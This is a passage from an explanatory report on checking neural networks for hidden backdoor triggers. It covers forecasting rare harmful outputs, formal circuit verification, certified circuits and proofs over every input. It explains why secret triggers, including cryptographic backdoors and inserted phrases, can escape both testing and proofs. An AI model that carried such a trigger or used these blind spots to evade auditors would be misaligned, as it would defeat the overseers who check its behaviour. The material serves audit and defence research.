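| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability of one specific answer for each substance, which takes much less computation than judging many complete answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

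The overall risk can be high even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues studied deployments at most 1,000 times the size of their tests, with prompts for both drawn from the same source. They did not study what happens when users or attackers start sending different kinds of prompts. A secret trigger is an extreme case of such a change. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the ten highest probabilities come from prompts that elicit the behavior for other reasons, and their trend can't be used to predict what the trigger would do. Ruling out such a trigger requires an argument that also covers untested inputs, such as a proof about a whole region of inputs.

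## Can a circuit be proved to match the model over a whole region of inputs?

A neural network verifier is a program that checks whether a property holds for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody runs. A proof rules out even rare exceptions that testing a sample of inputs could miss, but only within that region.

### What a verifier does

The user gives the verifier a network, a region of inputs, and a description of the outputs that count as failures. The verifier then either finds an input in the region that causes a failure, proves that there is none, or stops without an answer.

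Many verifiers begin by calculating bounds. For the earlier function f(x, t) = x + 10·max(0, t − 0.9), the region within 0.3 of (0.5, 0) in each variable has x between 0.2 and 0.8 and t between 0 and 0.3, since t can't be negative. Then t − 0.9 lies between −0.9 and −0.6, so the ReLU unit is off and f equals x at all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

In larger networks, the bounds can become too loose to prove anything. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but bounds that treat the units separately allow anything from −1 to 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, avoids much of this looseness. It bounds units with linear functions of the input, so that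 shared terms can cancel. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as one where a ReLU unit is on and one where it is off, and each split can double the number of cases.

### Running the circuit beside the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this verifier to find circuits. They hold the parts outside a circuit at a constant, such as zero, and call the circuit input-robust if

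|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of the chosen inputs

where f_C is the circuit's output, f is the model's, δ is the permitted error, and ε is the most that any one pixel can change.

Verifiers usually check one network at a time, so the researchers join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network that gives both the same input. In the region above, f and the simpler account x both lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so bounding them separately would allow a difference of up to 0.6. With a shared input, x cancels and the difference is 0.

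The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time. It accepts a removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit still matches the model throughout the region. A second version of the search, run for comparison, checked only the original images. Each search used three images, and there were 100 searches per dataset (129 for traffic signs).

| Dataset | Parts in the network | Average circuit size, images only | Robust circuits, images only | Average circuit size, certified | Average time, certified |
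|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

All the certified circuits were robust, which follows from how the search works. Most ordinary circuits failed under changes so small that people can barely see them, and a few more parts were enough to prevent this. The certified search was much slower, taking about 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10 instead of 0.23 seconds.

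The failure rate also depends on what counts as a match. On MNIST, 19% of the ordinary circuits passed when their score for the correct digit had to stay within 2 of the model's. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct digit keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% passed.

Larger regions make the explanations less useful, because the certified circuits can grow to include nearly the whole network and then explain very little. When the researchers raised the MNIST radius from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits passed, and the certified ones grew to an average of about 29 of the network's 31 neurons. Some of those neurons may be unnecessary, since the search keeps a part whenever the verifier can't finish its proof in time.

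### Varying the parts outside the circuit

Holding the other parts at zero is artificial, because their activations vary in a real run. Fixed averages can also be misleading, as in the name-completion task where they made a circuit outperform its own model. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while the other parts take the values they would have on another input z:

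|f_C(x, other parts as on z) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every z in the region

To check this, they run the full model on z and copy the activations of the parts outside the circuit into the circuit's run on x. Circuits found by setting the other parts to zero passed in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset, and those found with averages passed in 33% to 63%. These figures exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of the total on CIFAR-10. The certified circuits were again about the same size.

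Together, the two guarantees can also help the search avoid unnecessary parts. Suppose three parts compute a, b and b, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of b cancel, so the output is a. Removing both copies of b would leave the output unchanged, but removing any single part changes it, so a search that removes one part at a time stops with all three.

Hadad and colleagues prove that their search can't get stuck in this way if the circuit must satisfy both guarantees and the patching region contains the input region. They also have to assume that any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region could occur on a single input in that region. This is a strong assumption, because neurons that respond to the same input rarely vary independently.

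### A trigger outside the region

In the two-variable example, the simplest circuit computes x and leaves out the ReLU unit, which is the mechanism that responds to the trigger. A verifier would certify this circuit with zero error within 0.3 of (0.5, 0), or within any radius up to 0.9. The proof would be valid, but at t = 1 the circuit's output is too low by 1.

A radius of 1 would include the trigger, and the verifier could find the error even if random testing would almost never do so.

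But such a search may be impossible to complete in practice. With the cryptographic backdoors described earlier, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input that reveals the difference from the original model. An efficient verifier could therefore neither find the trigger nor prove that there is none, so it would have to stop without an answer.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) shows that a simplified kind of transformer, given slightly more capacity, can give a fixed answer on one set of inputs and keep its original output on all others. Examples from outside that set can't distinguish the modified transformer from the original, and neither can proofs about regions around those examples, unless a region overlaps the set.

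### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

A different kind of certificate addresses the instability of circuits when researchers choose different examples of the same task. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a circuit's parts are stable under a limited number of changes to the dataset. Their method can use any circuit-finding algorithm:

1. It deletes each example with probability p and runs the algorithm on what remains.
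2. It repeats this 1,000 times and records how often each part appears in the circuit.
3. It includes a part that appears in more than a share τ of the runs, excludes one that is absent from more than τ, and leaves the others undecided. Undecided parts don't go into the circuit.

The number of edits that the guarantee covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. If someone changes one example, the random deletion has a 60% chance of removing it, and then the change has no effect. A part's inclusion rate can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, which is still a majority. The method estimates these rates from samples, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

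This method works on much larger models than exact verification does, including GPT-2 Small and the image classifier ResNet-101. On a name-completion task, it produced circuits with 58% fewer connections than those from the standard method, at the same accuracy. For image classes, its circuits were smaller than ordinary circuits and more accurate (95% compared with 83%).

But the full image model's accuracy was only 78%, so these circuits don't match the model. Each test used images of a single class and measured how often the circuit recognized them, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. On a collection of difficult photographs, the circuits scored 94% and the full model scored 7%. The certificate shows only that the choice of parts is stable.

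This stability could make a trigger harder to notice. Suppose a part matters only when the trigger is present, and the method certifies its exclusion on clean data. If someone adds one triggered example, the guarantee implies that most runs will still exclude the part.

### Proofs that cover every input

On a small enough task, the region can include every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to prove a model's performance by running them all. The researchers also wanted to know whether understanding the mechanism could shorten the proof.

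The model's single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. Knowing this, the researchers could bound the model's accuracy on all other sequences by checking only those with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation.

| Proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Approximate number of arithmetic operations |
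|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check simpler sequences | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first. It guarantees less because the explanation is incomplete, and a proof has to assume that every unexplained part has the worst possible effect. Small unexplained effects can add up across components until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to using the method more widely.

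A proof of this kind can also test an explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares competing explanations of how small networks combine elements of mathematical groups. Its own explanation gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations do. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proves how an MLP performs its part of modular addition, a step that earlier work had not explained.

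These proofs cover every possible trigger in their region, but they guarantee only average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows the model to be wrong on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. If a backdoor affected a single sequence, that sequence could easily be among them. Ruling this out would require a guarantee for each input, or an accuracy bound too close to 100% to allow even one error.

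### From pixels to words

A small change to a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, usually doesn't produce another word, whereas a small change to an image produces another image. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. They found that small regions around sentences contain few other sentences, and that larger regions, which contain more, are harder to verify.

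They got better results by building each region around a sentence and several rewordings of it. Their example is a chatbot that must recognize when someone asks whether it is human. A language model reworded one such question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If this sentence falls inside the region, the proof guarantees the wrong answer for it.

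An inserted trigger phrase is also hard to cover because it changes the number of tokens. A region that covers only prompts of the original length can't include the prompt with the phrase added, however large its radius. The verifier would need a far larger region, with extra positions that could hold any token.

Working on one layer of GPT-2 at a time, Ladner and Althoff proved an upper limit on how much a transcoder or sparse autoencoder could differ from the part of the model it imitates, over a region of inputs built from synonyms. The limit was substantial at every layer and grew in later ones. Retraining the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 to make it easier to verify lowered the limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features could be proved to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. They attribute this partly to the model's sensitivity to synonyms.

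A region of inputs could not be followed through the whole model, so each layer's proof covers a new region built from sample activations. Joining the proofs would require showing that every output a layer produces from its region falls inside the next layer's region. At layer 6, the regions are still about five times too small for this.

Another approach is to list the prompts in advance. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this for a model the size of GPT-2 that has to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The circuit has three connections and chooses correctly on all 1,280 listed prompts. The proof also covers small changes to the final activations, but only for those prompts.

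To make the proof possible, Somani removed normalization from the model and replaced attention heads with short programs, so the proof applies to the altered model. On a similar task with brackets, a model needed all 144 of its attention heads to get every answer right. Even a simple behavior may therefore not have a small circuit that is exactly correct.

### The size of current networks and proofs

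The benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition give an idea of how far these tools are from handling large language models. The vision transformer benchmark uses two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, about 100,000 times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter language model. Their designers also replaced the usual normalization with a simpler kind. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters.

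Some of its other networks are much larger, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the difficulty of a proof also depends on how many inputs vary. Some of the tests on that classifier change only one pixel, and another benchmark has networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary. Searching for an unknown trigger in text would require letting many tokens vary at once.

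Verification tools are improving. The competition introduced a new format that can describe properties of several networks together, which should make it easier to compare a circuit with its model. Ladner and colleagues report that the second-place verifier took two months to build with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Faster development may help verifiers handle larger networks, but auditors will still have to choose a region that contains the trigger.
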